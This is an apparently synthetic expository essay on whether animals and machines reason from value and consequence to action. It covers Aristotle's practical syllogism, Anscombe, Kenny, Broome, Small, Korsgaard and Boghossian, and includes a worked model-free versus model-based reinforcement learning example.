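# Whether animals and machines reason from value and consequence to action

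## What practical reasoning is, and what it would mean for an animal or a machine to do it

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. A man who knows that the last train leaves at ten, wants to sleep at home and therefore gets up from the dinner table has reasoned practically. His neighbour, who concludes from the same timetable that the line has only one track, has reasoned about what is true, which philosophers call theoretical reasoning. Whether a rat or a computer program ever reasons practically is harder to settle, because the answer depends on how knowledge and desire must lead to action for the process to count as reasoning.

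Aristotle gave a famous account of that step in *On the Motion of Animals* (*De Motu Animalium*, 701a), a short treatise on how animals move themselves. He asks why people sometimes think and then act, and sometimes think and do nothing. He answers by comparing action with proof. In a science, someone who holds two premises together grasps the conclusion at once, while in conduct the two premises lead to an action. For example, someone who thinks that every man should walk, and that he is a man, walks straightaway. If he thinks instead that no man should walk, he stays where he is, and Aristotle treats staying put as the same type of result.

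Aristotle's longest example concerns a coat (a cloak in some translations). A man needs a covering, and a coat is a covering, so he needs a coat. He ought to make what he needs, so he must make a coat. Aristotle says this conclusion, "I must make a coat", is an action. The man then works backwards from this conclusion. Making a coat first requires some other thing B, and B requires A, so he begins by getting A. It is a little odd to call a conclusion with "must" in it an action, and philosophers still disagree about whether practical inference ends in an action, an intention or a judgment about what to do.

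Aristotle sorts the premises into two kinds, "of the good and of the possible". The value premise presents an end as good (the man needs a covering). The consequence premise links an act to that end (making a cloak would give him one). The action follows only if nothing prevents it. The end may only appear good. Obvious premises can go unstated, since a person who thinks walking is good for people does not stop to reflect that he is a person.

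A few lines later, Aristotle extends what sounds like an account of human deliberation to living things in general. In his example of a thirsty creature, appetite supplies the want, perception, imagination or thought supplies the information that this is drink, and the creature drinks. Within a page of comparing this process to a proof, he also compares it to the workings of mechanical puppets, in which one tiny movement releases the levers and sets the whole figure going. He notes that, unlike a puppet's parts, which keep their character, an animal's parts grow warm or cold and swell or shrink when it perceives or imagines something.

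Readers disagree about how to interpret Aristotle's "practical syllogism", a label he did not use himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025) argues that he wanted a single explanation for every animal that can move itself, including insects, and used inference as an analogy for how perceiving a desired object triggers movement. In this analogy, "Every man should walk" represents a desire, "I am a man" represents an awareness, and walking follows as promptly as a conclusion follows from its premises. A longer-standing tradition reads the syllogism as a description of human deliberation. If the syllogism is a literal description and also covers dogs, a thirsty dog that goes to its bowl is inferring. If it is an analogy, the dog is doing something like inferring, but the likeness may be superficial.

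### Four conditions

Taken literally, the cloak example requires four things of an agent:

- It values an end. (Call this the value condition.)
- It represents some act as producing that end (the consequence condition).
- It gets from these two to the result by inference, and not merely because the two states cause the result (the inference condition).
- The result is an action (the action condition).

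This list is this report's own way of organizing the debate. Aristotle has no such list, and someone who thinks that acting just is drawing the conclusion will object to separating inference from action. The list still helps locate disagreements, because an agent can meet some of the conditions and not others.

A person who knows that salt melts ice but has no interest in melting any has a consequence premise but no value premise to combine with it. A farmer who wants rain but knows no way to bring it about lacks the consequence premise.

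The inference condition is the hardest to define. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and whose nerves then make him serve in exactly that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) retells the case to show that a belief can dispose someone to an act he has no desire to perform. In a variant of the case, the player would quite like to lose because his opponent is his boss. The thought of how easily he could do it makes his hand shake, and he double faults. He valued an end and knew an act that would bring it about, and these two states caused the act, but he did not double fault for that reason. One proposal for what is missing is the taking condition, which says that a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw it because of that. A large part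 of the dispute over animals is about whether this is the right condition to add and whether a creature without language could satisfy it.

How hard the action condition is to meet depends on what counts as an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense in which fire does not. The entry also describes a tradition, going back at least to Plato and Aristotle, that sets apart what humans do intentionally, such as making phone calls or knitting a sweater, as an exercise of reason. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, distinguishes actions from mere acts by how an act is connected to its end. In an example from the Encyclopedia's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, setting the table is a mere act, but setting the table to be ready before the guests arrive is an action, because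 a principle of choice binds the act to its end. She requires the agent as a whole to identify with that principle. A cat may well act in the sense that fire does not without acting in Korsgaard's sense.

### Belief, desire and intention

Philosophers usually describe what goes into and comes out of practical reasoning in terms of three states of mind.

Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas intentions are supposed to make the world fit them. Someone who believes the shop is open should drop the belief on finding it shut. But someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday has no reason to drop the intention on noticing that she has not yet gone; she is supposed to go. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* compares intentions to an architect's blueprints and contrasts them with sketches of a finished building.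 The difference has made some philosophers suspicious of the idea of practical reason. Reason seems to be a capacity for getting things right about the world, and they doubt that it could, by itself, produce a state whose function is to change the world.

The answer depends partly on how one distinguishes practical from theoretical reasoning. On one view, theoretical reasoning deals with facts and their explanation, and practical reasoning deals with what one ought to do. On another view, which the same entry calls arguably better, both deal with an "ought". Theoretical reasoning weighs reasons for believing something, above all evidence that it is true, and practical reasoning weighs reasons for doing something. The second view makes it less anomalous for reasoning to end in an intention. Both kinds of reasoning are fallible. For example, people go on reading a mystery novel for another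 hour while judging that they should get back to work, which philosophers call weakness of will, or akrasia.

Desire is harder to define than belief. A popular theory, which Michael Smith has stated most clearly, holds that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* likely to bring it about. This refines the simplest theory, which defines desire as a disposition to act so as to bring something about and so absurdly implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. On the refined theory, an animal can have desires only if it has beliefs about what its acts lead to, so this definition already includes part of the consequence condition. Rival theories define desire by something other than action, for instance by the desired thing's seeming good to whoever desires it.

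In 1963 Donald Davidson explained acting for a reason in terms of belief and desire. A person's reason for an act consists of a favourable attitude towards acts with some feature and a belief that this act has the feature. The two parts resemble Aristotle's two premises, though Davidson treated them as states of mind that explain the act and said little in that account about any inference between them. He later decided that he had left out intentions that have not yet led to action. A reviewer can intend to write a book review before she has opened the book, when there is no action yet for her reason to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists three things that the word covers: intending to do something later, doing one thing with the intention of doing another, and doing something intentionally. Most philosophers since Davidson changed his mind have treated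 intention as a separate state, one that involves a commitment that even a very strong desire does not. Somebody torn between two restaurants may want one more than the other all afternoon but intend to go there only once he has decided.

Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* shaped much of this discussion, preferred to look at the order within the action itself. In her example, a man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he could say that he is working a pump, and asked why he is doing that, he could say that he is sending water up to a house. The water is poisoned, and he hopes that killing the people who live there will bring about a change of regime. Each answer places the action within a wider one that it serves. Anscombe thought the questions must stop at a description under which the thing appears desirable, such as pleasant, healthy, or the start of a better future. In Aristotle's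 terms, the series of answers supplies the consequence premises and this final description supplies the value premise.

### Stored values and computed values

Neuroscientists have borrowed a vocabulary for choice from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state performs an action, receives a number called the reward and passes to a new state. Its policy is its rule for picking actions, which Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a function π(s, a) that gives the probability that the agent performs action a in state s. The agent adjusts its policy with experience to increase its return, the reward it collects over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. A value estimate is a prediction of that future reward. These words don't have their everyday meanings here. Reward is the score that training increases, and calling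 it reward does not settle whether the system wants anything or regards anything as good.

*Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes two broad ways to choose an action in this framework. Under model-based control, the agent uses a model of its surroundings to work out what each action would lead to. This model has three parts: how actions take the agent from one state to another, which outcomes it finds in each state, and how much each outcome is currently worth to it. Textbook reinforcement learning usually merges the last two parts into a single reward function. Daw and colleagues keep them separate because hunger changes how much a food pellet is worth, but not whether the pellet is there. Under model-free control, the agent doesn't work out consequences. It stores a number for each action, learned from how well that action has turned out in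 the past, and uses these numbers to choose.

A small example shows where the two differ. Pressing a lever yields sugar with probability 0.8, and pulling a chain yields a food pellet with probability 0.5. Each food is worth 1, and no food is worth 0.

The model-free agent learns by nudging. After every press it moves the lever's stored value a fraction of the way, say a tenth, towards the reward it has just received:

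new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

Over many presses, the stored values settle around 0.8 for the lever and 0.5 for the chain. The model-based agent learns the probabilities and the worth of each food separately and multiplies them when it has to choose, getting 0.8 × 1 for the lever and 0.5 × 1 for the chain. Both agents prefer the lever, so an observer could not tell them apart.

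Now sugar becomes worthless to the agent, perhaps because it has eaten its fill or has fallen ill after tasting sugar away from the lever. The model-free agent keeps pressing the lever, because nothing has changed its stored values of 0.8 for the lever and 0.5 for the chain. The model-based agent computes 0.8 × 0 = 0 for the lever and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the chain, so it switches to the chain at once.

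The lever's effect can also change while the sugar keeps its value. If someone partly blocks the tube behind the lever, in full view, the model-based agent now expects sugar from only one press in ten. It therefore values pressing the lever at 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and again goes to the chain, while the other agent keeps pressing the lever.

| Situation | Lever, stored | Chain, stored | Lever, computed | Chain, computed |
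| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After training | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Sugar worthless | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Lever's tube blocked | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

(The agent has to see the tube. If it could learn of the blockage only by pressing, the same presses would begin to correct the stored value as well.)

The model-free agent can eventually adjust. If it keeps pressing for worthless sugar, each press brings a reward of 0 and reduces the lever's stored value by a tenth. After five presses that value is about 0.47, below the chain's. A fair test therefore has to take place before the agent gets that practice. Psychologists use a method called outcome devaluation, in which they lower the worth of an outcome and then check whether the animal still performs the act that used to produce it, without delivering the outcome during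 the check. They call behaviour that adjusts straight away goal-directed and behaviour that continues regardless habit, and rats show both.

The worth of sugar and the effect of the lever both went into the stored 0.8, but neither can be recovered from it, so it is not really a summary of the two premises. A lever that gave sugar only 40 per cent of the time, with sugar worth 2, would have left the same number. The model-based agent stores each premise separately and can revise one without changing the other. The arithmetic does not settle whether the agent's multiplication amounts to an inference.

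Storing values is still useful, because an agent that computes everything soon runs out of time. With two possible actions at each step, a ten-step plan means comparing 1,024 sequences, and a twenty-step plan means comparing over a million. The agent can examine only some of the sequences and risk missing a reward or a danger, or it can look a few steps ahead and use stored values for the rest. Daw and colleagues therefore treat pure model-free and pure model-based control as two ends of a spectrum.

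### Four views

Philosophers have given four main answers to the question of whether any of this is practical reasoning. They disagree about which of the conditions to accept and how much each one requires.

According to the view that action is inferred from the good, practical reasoning meets all four conditions in a strong form. On this view, to value an end is to see something good in it (a thesis called "the guise of the good"), and the agent's conclusion is the action itself.

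Others hold that only a self-conscious thinker can infer. They can accept every condition on the list, but they emphasize the inference condition, which they explain using the taking condition. They add that taking premises to support a conclusion requires some awareness of one's own thinking. On this view, a rat might want the pellet, know that pulling the chain brings it, and pull the chain without having reasoned.

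A third view keeps the value, consequence and action conditions but requires much less for inference. The agent must represent value and consequence separately, and the two representations must combine to produce the act because of what each represents. The agent need not have any view about whether one supports the other. The model-based agent at the lever may meet this standard, but the model-free agent does not.

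The view that desire needs no judgment of value concerns only the value condition. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) contrasts two dominant conceptions of desire, one on which desires are states that move people to act and one on which they are positive evaluations. Defenders of the view side with the first. They accept that an agent must have an end, but they hold that it only has to want the end, not judge it good or perceive it as good. They can accept the consequence and action conditions unchanged and take any position on inference, so their view is compatible with the claim that separate representations are enough. It conflicts with the guise of the good, as the example of a rat shows, because a rat seems to want to get away from a cat and seems to have no idea of goodness.

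## The view that an action is the conclusion of an inference from the good

Anscombe revived Aristotle's claim that reasoning can end in an action. In *Intention* (1957), she complained that philosophers had mistaken practical reasoning for ordinary reasoning about a practical subject. They treated it as a way of proving statements such as "I ought to go to the market", much as an economist might prove a statement about prices. According to *The Practicality of Practical Inference* (Small, 2022), Anscombe agreed that practical reasoning has its own subject matter, but thought that its premises also support the conclusion in a different way. In her view, the premises show what is good about doing something, and the person concludes by doing it.

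One of Anscombe's examples is a man looking at a dish of pigs' tripe. He reflects that vitamin X is good for all men over 60, that tripe is full of vitamin X, that he is a man over 60 and that here is some tripe. So he takes some. His premises give him a reason to eat the tripe, though they don't prove that he will or even that he must. Anscombe insisted that a man who acts on such considerations is still reasoning.

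He also has to want the vitamin, or the health it brings, so many philosophers would put "I want to stay healthy" first among his premises. In *Intention*, Anscombe held that the first premise must mention something wanted, but that "I want" does not belong among the premises. Someone who wants a Jersey cow and hears that the Hereford market has good ones will go to Hereford, while someone trying to ruin the farm may stay away because of the same fact. What each person wants determines whether the fact counts for or against going, so the want isn't a further fact to add to the premises.

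Alvarez (2010), in *Reasons for Action and Practical Reasoning*, defends Anscombe by arguing that a premise should pick out something that makes the act look worth doing, which "I want to" seldom does. If someone moves house because her books no longer fit, her reason is the lack of space, not a fact about her own mind. A desire can sometimes be a premise, as when a man alarmed at wanting chocolate all day reasons from his craving to seeing a doctor. But here the craving is a symptom, and he acts on his desire to be well.

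Anscombe keeps the end separate from the premises, which lets her distinguish good reasoning from good ends. On her account, practical reasoning can be valid even if its end is bad, just as a proof can be valid even if its premises are false. For example, the man at the pump, who is poisoning a household to bring about a change of regime, may make no mistake in choosing his means.

To explain why the conclusion is the act itself rather than a thought about the act, Anscombe starts from the order of means and ends inside an action, such as the one that leads from the man's moving arm to the poisoned household. The man need not have recited any of these steps to himself. Anscombe thought it absurd to read Aristotle's syllogisms as transcripts of people's thoughts. They describe an order that exists in the action whenever somebody does one thing in order to do another.

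Small adds that what a person does when she takes a means to an end depends on the end. The belief that it will rain is the same whether it came from the forecast or from the look of the sky. But a woman walking to the station to catch a train will turn back if she hears that the trains have stopped, while a woman walking there for exercise will not. On Small's account, the first woman concludes "walking to the station in order to catch the train", not just "walking to the station", and only the action has that whole structure.

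Sergio Tenenbaum, another defender of the view, argues for it by comparing desire with perception. His *Appearances of the Good* (2007) treats a desire as, roughly, an appearance of something as good. A cake looks good to a person as a stick in water looks bent, and he may accept or reject the appearance. Acting intentionally is a way of accepting it. If that is right, someone who acts has already made up his mind about what is good and needs no further step to get from the judgment to the act.

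### An argument that runs backwards

The view faces a logical puzzle. Someone might reason, "I want to get to work; if I drive, I will get to work; so I will drive." As a proof that the speaker will drive, this is a fallacy, because the speaker could get to work by train. It has the same form as "The street is wet; if it has rained, the street is wet; so it has rained."

Many philosophers respond by counting only reasoning to a *necessary* means as valid. If the speaker cannot get to work without driving, then his getting to work implies that he drives, and the inference is deductively valid. But this rule excludes much sensible conduct. A hungry person who eats a sandwich could have eaten soup, so by this rule she has not reasoned her way to eating the sandwich. One defence of the rule is that she must have had some reason to prefer the sandwich, such as speed. Her real end was then to eat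 as quickly as possible, and the sandwich was necessary for that. Small replies that she may have had no reason for the preference. Even if she noticed that the sandwich was quicker, she may have adopted speed as an aim only in choosing the sandwich. He also points out that a necessary step is worth taking only as part of something sufficient for the end. Starting the car, for example, is pointless if the garage door won't open.

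Anthony Kenny proposed in 1966 that practical inference has rules of its own. The rules of ordinary logic ensure that nobody passes from truths to a falsehood. Kenny wanted rules to ensure that nobody passes from a plan that will satisfy his desires to a plan that will not. He called the property that these rules preserve satisfactoriness. His inferences start and end with "fiats", which describe how things are to be and which Anscombe marked with an exclamation mark. The new logic is the mirror image of the old one:

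- Ordinary logic: I drive. If I drive, I get to work. Therefore, I get to work.
- Kenny's logic: I get to work! If I drive, I get to work. Therefore, I drive!

More generally, a person with goal G and factual beliefs F may infer plan A whenever A and F together entail G. This removes the fallacy because the reasoner claims only that driving would satisfy the goal, and is not trying to prove that the driving will happen.

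A further goal can defeat such a conclusion. Suppose a woman wants to be in London by four, and the two o'clock train will get her there in time. Catching that train is satisfactory. But suppose she also wants to have lunch with her sister, which will last until half past two. Her plan has to achieve both, and catching the two o'clock rules out the lunch. The conclusion no longer follows, although everything she believed about the train is still true. Wanting to keep to a vegetarian diet would defeat the conclusion of the man with the tripe in the same way. This cannot happen in a deductive proof. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, it follows that Socrates is mortal, whatever else we learn about him.

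Anscombe rejected Kenny's proposal in her 1970s essay "Practical Inference". She thought it comical that his rules leave out reasoning to means that are necessary but not sufficient. Under them, "I start the engine!" doesn't follow from "I get to work!", because starting the engine does not by itself get anyone to work. The rules also allow inferences they shouldn't. Buying bread and whistling entails buying bread, so "I buy bread and whistle!" follows from "I buy bread!" Kenny defended the rules by saying that they only *permit* this plan, and that anyone who objects to the whistling should list its absence among her goals. But whistling does nothing towards getting the bread, so nobody could be whistling for that purpose.

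Her most basic objection was that Kenny didn't need a second logic. Suppose that if certain substances are in the soil, plants will feed on them, and that if plants feed on them, they will grow spectacularly. A botanist who finds the substances in the soil predicts the growth. A gardener who wants the growth puts the substances in the soil. Both rely on the same two statements and the same logical relation between them, and they differ only in how they use it. Small compares Kenny's proposal to the claim that the road from Thebes to Athens is different from the road from Athens to Thebes.

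Anscombe concluded that it hardly matters whether we speak of two kinds of inference. Small agrees with her that an inference is practical because of its use, but he thinks she underrated how much that use changes the premises. An "if" statement can be true even when the act is not a means to the end, as with the whistling, or when the agent cannot do it. If the railway cancels the two o'clock train, it may still be true that catching it would get the woman to London by four, and in Kenny's logic she could still derive "I catch the two o'clock!"

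Small therefore replaces the "if" with a relation between things that a person can do, "I can do B by doing A", which holds only if the person has both the ability and the opportunity. He borrows an example from Anton Ford. Someone may know that snipping the wire between the detonator and the explosive would disarm a bomb, but the knowledge is useless to him if he can't tell which wire that is. He has to recognize that snipping *this* wire, in front of him, is snipping that one, and he has to be able to snip it. So perception and skill are part of the reasoning itself, which is unfinished until it reaches something the person can simply do. Small can also accommodate the engine, since a driver may infer that she should start it, provided that she also infers the rest of the drive.

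This seems a better answer to the puzzle than Kenny's because it explains why the whistling and the cancelled train are no use to anyone. It also raises the standard for having a consequence premise, since the agent has to grasp a fact about what leads to what as something it can use.

### Action, intention or belief

In 1978 Joseph Raz distinguished three things that philosophers had taken to be the conclusion of practical reasoning: an action, an intention, and a belief about what one ought to do.

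Raz himself later defended the view that the conclusion is a belief, and Robert Audi holds a similar view. This has the advantage of leaving ordinary logic as it is. It also fits Raz's test for valid arguments, that there must be something wrong with anyone who accepts the premises and refuses the conclusion. A man can accept everything about vitamin X and still leave the tripe alone because he took a vitamin pill that morning. Nothing is wrong with him, so by Raz's test he had no valid argument for eating it.

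Fink (2013), in *What is (Correct) Practical Reasoning?*, objects that reasoning may still be incomplete when it reaches a belief about what one ought to do. Someone reading a mystery novel may judge that she should get back to work and yet go on reading. For Fink, she still has to move from the belief to an intention, and her reasoning becomes practical only with that step. Someone who thinks practical reasoning can end in a belief could answer that her reasoning was complete and that her will failed afterwards. The two sides disagree about where reasoning stops, and weakness of will alone cannot show which of them is right.

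John Broome argues for intention, and Fink adopts his explanation of why such reasoning is correct. Ralph intends to attend a philosophy seminar. He believes that to attend it he must be at the faculty at 4.30, so he forms the intention to be there at 4.30. On Broome's account, to believe something is to take it as true, and to intend something is to be set to *make* it true. What Ralph believes and intends can be written out as an ordinary argument:

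1. Ralph will attend the seminar.
2. For Ralph to attend, he must be at the faculty at 4.30.
3. Therefore, Ralph will be at the faculty at 4.30.

The argument is valid, so Ralph cannot rationally be set to make (1) true and accept (2) without being set to make (3) true. Broome needs no special logic to explain this, but his explanation covers only necessary means. If Ralph could also attend by video from home, (1) would no longer imply (3), although going to the faculty would still be a sensible way to attend. Kenny's rules explain the inference to a sufficient means like this one, but not the inference to a necessary means that Broome explains.

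Fink gives several arguments against the view that the conclusion of reasoning is an action. Aristotle himself said that the action follows only if nothing prevents it, so someone can reach the conclusion and not act. A man who has decided to take a walk may hear the phone ring, or forget. Also, someone who decides in March to travel in June seems to have finished reasoning in March, when there is no journey yet. These arguments rest on a simple picture of reasoning as a mental process that leads from some states of mind to another. A walk is not a state of mind, so reasoning cannot end in one. Fink admits that his definition of reasoning already excludes action as a conclusion, but he thinks this does no harm because he finds the view implausible on other grounds.

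Someone who holds that the conclusion is an action has a fair reply to some of these cases. A mathematician interrupted by the phone before the last line of a proof has not drawn the conclusion, even if she has every premise, and one could say the same of the man who never sets off on his walk. The June journey is harder for this view to explain. Small would say that the plan made in March is incomplete because it does not yet include anything the traveller can do immediately. That may be so, but she has plainly concluded something. Alvarez allows practical reasoning to end either in an action or in a decision about the future. This concession weakens the view only a little, since it still holds that reasoning can end in an action.

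In *Practical Shape* (2018), Jonathan Dancy answers the claim that reasoning only connects states of mind. In his view, people reason from what they believe, not from their believing it. A woman who smells smoke reasons from the fact that the house is on fire. That fact is not a state of mind, so it is unclear why her reasoning should have to end in one. The fire is a reason to believe that the roof will fall, and it is just as directly a reason to leave. Her belief and her leaving are both responses to it. She leaves for a purpose and knows what she is doing, so her leaving is more than a bodily movement like a twitch.

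This answer deals with the argument from the definition of reasoning, but as Small notes, Dancy gives up the notions of premise, conclusion, inference and validity in his account of practical reasoning. An action can then be the result of reasoning, but it isn't literally inferred. Anyone who wants a literal inference that ends in action still needs something like Small's relation between means and ends.

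### Wanting what is bad

The view also makes a claim about ends, known as the guise of the good. Orsi, in *The modern guise of the good*, applies it to desires as well as intentional actions, so that people see some good in anything they want or do on purpose. Anscombe held that wanting aims at good as judgment aims at truth, even though people want bad things and judge falsely. She also held that good takes many forms, and that an answer to "What for?" can end the questioning without being acceptable. Her example in *Intention* is a Nazi whose answer, that it befits him to spend his last hour killing Jews, shows what he sees in the act. She added that one can attack such reasoning even when it contains no fallacy.

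One of the main arguments for the thesis is that people who act for a reason can make sense of what they are doing. *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* (Boswell 2018) explains that, on this thesis, an act makes sense to the person doing it if and only if it seems good to her. The paper opens with a man called Dave, who was walking down a quiet street one night when it struck him that he should kneel in front of an approaching car. He did so, and the car stopped just in time. The act had seemed to him to make perfect sense, but when the driver asked what he was doing, Dave had no idea. The case poses a problem for a simple version of the argument, because an act can apparently strike someone as the thing to do and still baffle him. Kieran Setiya similarly objects that seeing an act as good is not enough to make it intelligible. Boswell replies that the objection has force only because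 defenders of the thesis have said so little about what intelligibility involves.

Michael Stocker attacked the thesis itself in *Desiring the Bad* (1979). People who are depressed, exhausted or in despair may see what would be good and feel no desire to pursue it. Someone in a rage may want to hurt another person because it will hurt, without supposing that any good will come of it.

Listlessness does not refute the guise of the good, which holds that whoever wants something sees good in it. The listless person sees good in something without wanting it, which refutes only the converse claim that seeing good is enough for wanting. Still, her condition shows that seeing good cannot be the whole explanation of why anyone is moved to act. She may also accept every premise of an inference to taking a walk, both about its value and about how to take one, and still stay in bed. This would not have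 troubled Anscombe, who denied that logic compels anyone to draw a conclusion, whether in thought or in action.

The desire to do harm challenges the view more directly. Milton's Satan resolves, "Evil, be thou my good", and Anscombe argued that even he must see something good in this, such as the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. David Velleman replied in "The Guise of the Good" (1992) that a Satan who pursues evil for the sake of freedom is still pursuing the good as he understands it, whereas Satan is supposed to want evil because it is evil. In the wider debate, according to Willows's *Good, Actually* (2022), critics tend to point to people who seem to act against the good, and supporters classify the acts as errors. On the supporters' account, an angry man mistakes the satisfaction of hurting someone for a good worth having.

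The trouble with this reply is that a defender can always give it. If revenge, freedom and sheer defiance all count as apparent goods, it is hard to say what would refute the thesis. Anscombe's own text raises another difficulty, because she allowed that a person who is acting intentionally may answer the question "Why?" with "For no particular reason." She also held that there would be no intentional action if that were the *only* answer anyone ever gave. This suggests that the general practice of acting intentionally depends on ends that people see as good, but that not every act does. That weaker claim is easier to believe, and it is all that an account of inference requires, because someone who acts for no particular reason has not inferred anything.

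### What the view implies for animals and machines

Anscombe thought that animals, too, can act intentionally. Near the start of *Intention* she writes that "brutes" can have intentions although they cannot express them. *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (Richter 2020) traces the remark to a disagreement with her teacher Wittgenstein, who had called a cat's stalking of a bird the natural expression of an intention. Anscombe objected to the word "expression". A person can state an intention and then fail to carry it out, or lie about it, and a cat can do neither. *Anscombe on Animal Intention*, a 2012 recording, explains the difference by pointing out that a cat's crouch is a step towards catching the bird, whereas saying "I am going to catch that bird" usually is not.

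Later in the book Anscombe returns to the cat and finds in its behaviour the same order she had found in the actions of the man at the pump. People say that the cat is stalking a bird *in* crouching and slinking along, which describes one thing it is doing in terms of something further. In another of her examples, a bird lands on a twig to peck at some seed and gets stuck because the twig is smeared with bird-lime, a glue for trapping birds. The bird landed on the twig intentionally but did not land in bird-lime intentionally. Anscombe thought this distinction does not require the bird to have any thoughts about descriptions.

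Anscombe's readers disagree about what entitles anyone to attribute an intention to an animal. Richard Moran and Martin Stone argue that only a statement of an intention provides the standard for telling whether it has succeeded or failed. Martin Gustafsson objects that this would make animal intention a fiction, since a bird never states anything. In his view, people rely on knowledge of what is good for that kind of bird. Richter replies that a dog may be trying to eat chocolate, which is bad for dogs, and that one can often simply see what an animal is trying to do.

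Richter is surely right about the chocolate, but his point raises a problem for the guise of the good. Anscombe said that the good involved in wanting is what the agent *conceives* to be good, and nothing in the dog's behaviour shows that it has any conception of goodness. If the dog sees no good in the chocolate, then either it does not want the chocolate in the relevant sense or the thesis is false of dogs.

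Amir Saemi's *Aiming at the good* (2015) tries to avoid this choice by weakening the thesis. Saemi wants a version that includes animals, doesn't over-intellectualize action, and allows people to do things they know to be bad. His proposal relies on a teleological conception of desire and similar states, which explains them by what they aim at. For comparison, a dog that believes there is a cat up the tree is wrong if the tree is empty, even if the dog has no concept of truth. If desire aims at the good much as belief aims at truth, an animal's desire can go wrong without the animal having judged anything good.

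This version can include the dog, but it removes the value premise that the inference needed. If the aim belongs to desire as such and the animal doesn't represent it, the animal can't infer anything from it. Saemi's version therefore supports the claim that animals act for the good more than the claim that they *conclude* anything from it.

Much of what Small adds to Anscombe's account is the ability to recognize an opportunity and take it. Some animals have this ability to a high degree, such as a cat that sees a gap in a hedge as a way through. But Small also holds that a practical premise is a first-person thought, and that someone who thinks it is aware of thinking it for the sake of the end, since otherwise she might only be daydreaming. This requirement is close to the taking condition, and few people would claim that a cat has such awareness.

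A machine would have to meet the same requirements. A route planner that prints "turn left" has at most reached a judgment or an instruction, while a self-driving car that turns has at least produced the right kind of result. The car would also need to connect the turn with its destination as something it can itself do on this road. Storing the fact that left turns at this junction lead to the motorway would not be enough, since a passenger could know that equally well.

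Whether the reasoner must share the end is a harder question. Anscombe imagined a man who tells a subordinate that he wants a message to reach a third person by four o'clock, and that it won't get there unless the subordinate takes it. The subordinate takes it, though he neither shares the aim nor believes what he was told. Anscombe thought that the subordinate still draws the conclusion of a practical inference. If she is right, a machine that carries out its user's instructions might draw such conclusions without wanting anything.

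Small rejects the example. He argues that the subordinate must have some aim of his own, such as keeping his job or staying out of trouble. This aim would show as soon as the instructions turned out to be inadequate, because he would then have to decide whether to follow them anyway or get the message there by another route. On Small's account, a delivery robot in the same position would need an aim of its own to settle which to do. Saemi's weaker thesis would not require the robot to judge that aim good, but it would require that the aim could in some sense be bad for the robot to have. For a dog, one can at least point to the harm that chocolate does. It is much less clear what would make an aim bad for a robot, since an aim that is bad for the robot's owner need not be bad for the robot.

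## The view that only a self-conscious thinker can draw a practical inference

On Small's account, someone who reasons her way to an action is aware of thinking about the means for the sake of the end. Other philosophers require a similar awareness in every inference, not just inferences about what to do. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes remembering on waking that it rained in the night, knowing that if it rained then the streets are wet, and concluding that the streets are wet. He asks what makes this an inference and not just three thoughts in a row.

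Inference requires more than earlier thoughts causing a later one. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. The first belief helped cause the second, but he did not infer one from the other.

The coffee example might fail to be an inference only because the causal route is indirect, so Boghossian offers a case with a direct one. Whenever a habitually depressed man thinks "I am having so much fun", he immediately thinks "Yet there is so much suffering in the world." The first thought causes the second directly, and because of its content, but the man has not inferred the second from the first.

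Adapting an idea from the logician Gottlob Frege, Boghossian argues that the man neither takes the first thought to support the second nor thinks the second for that reason. He therefore fails what Boghossian named the taking condition. The condition allows for bad reasoning, since a thinker may be wrong about the support. The idea behind it is that inferring is something a person does to work out what follows from his beliefs.

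Boghossian adds that the condition explains why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but no ordinary person can take the axioms to support it without going through the long proof.

*What is inference?* sets practical reasoning aside, but the same gap appears there. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, imagines a manager, Richard, who wants a subordinate to think well of him and believes that she is very rich. Together, this desire and belief always cause him to favour her, although he is convinced that favouritism does not impress rich people. But her wealth is not his reason for favouring her, because he doesn't think it counts in favour of doing so.

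### Stepping back from a motive

Christine Korsgaard gave the best-known practical version of the view in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Suppose a woman is furious with a colleague and wants to send him a rude email. She can notice the urge, step back from it and ask whether it gives her a reason to send the email. Korsgaard holds that this ability to step back makes the woman a rational agent. Once she has asked the question, she cannot settle it by how strong the urge is, and if she sends the email, she has treated her anger as a reason.

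A dog that sees a cat runs after it. If its owner calls, the dog may feel two conflicting impulses and follow the stronger. But in Korsgaard's view, it cannot ask whether wanting to chase the cat is a reason to chase it, because its attention is on the cat rather than on its own desire.

Korsgaard accepts that animals act and that they are clever. Her later work distinguishes intelligence, which is about how things in the world are connected, from reason, which is about the connection between one's own attitudes and what they incline one to do. A crow that learns to open a latch has intelligence, and it may meet the value and consequence conditions. Her argument concerns the inference condition, the step from wanting the food and understanding the latch to opening it.

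People rarely question their motives, however. Someone who grabs an umbrella on her way out has not asked herself whether wanting to stay dry is a reason to take it, yet she seems to act for a reason. Korsgaard can say she *could* have asked, but it is unclear how an ability she did not use makes her action different from a dog's.

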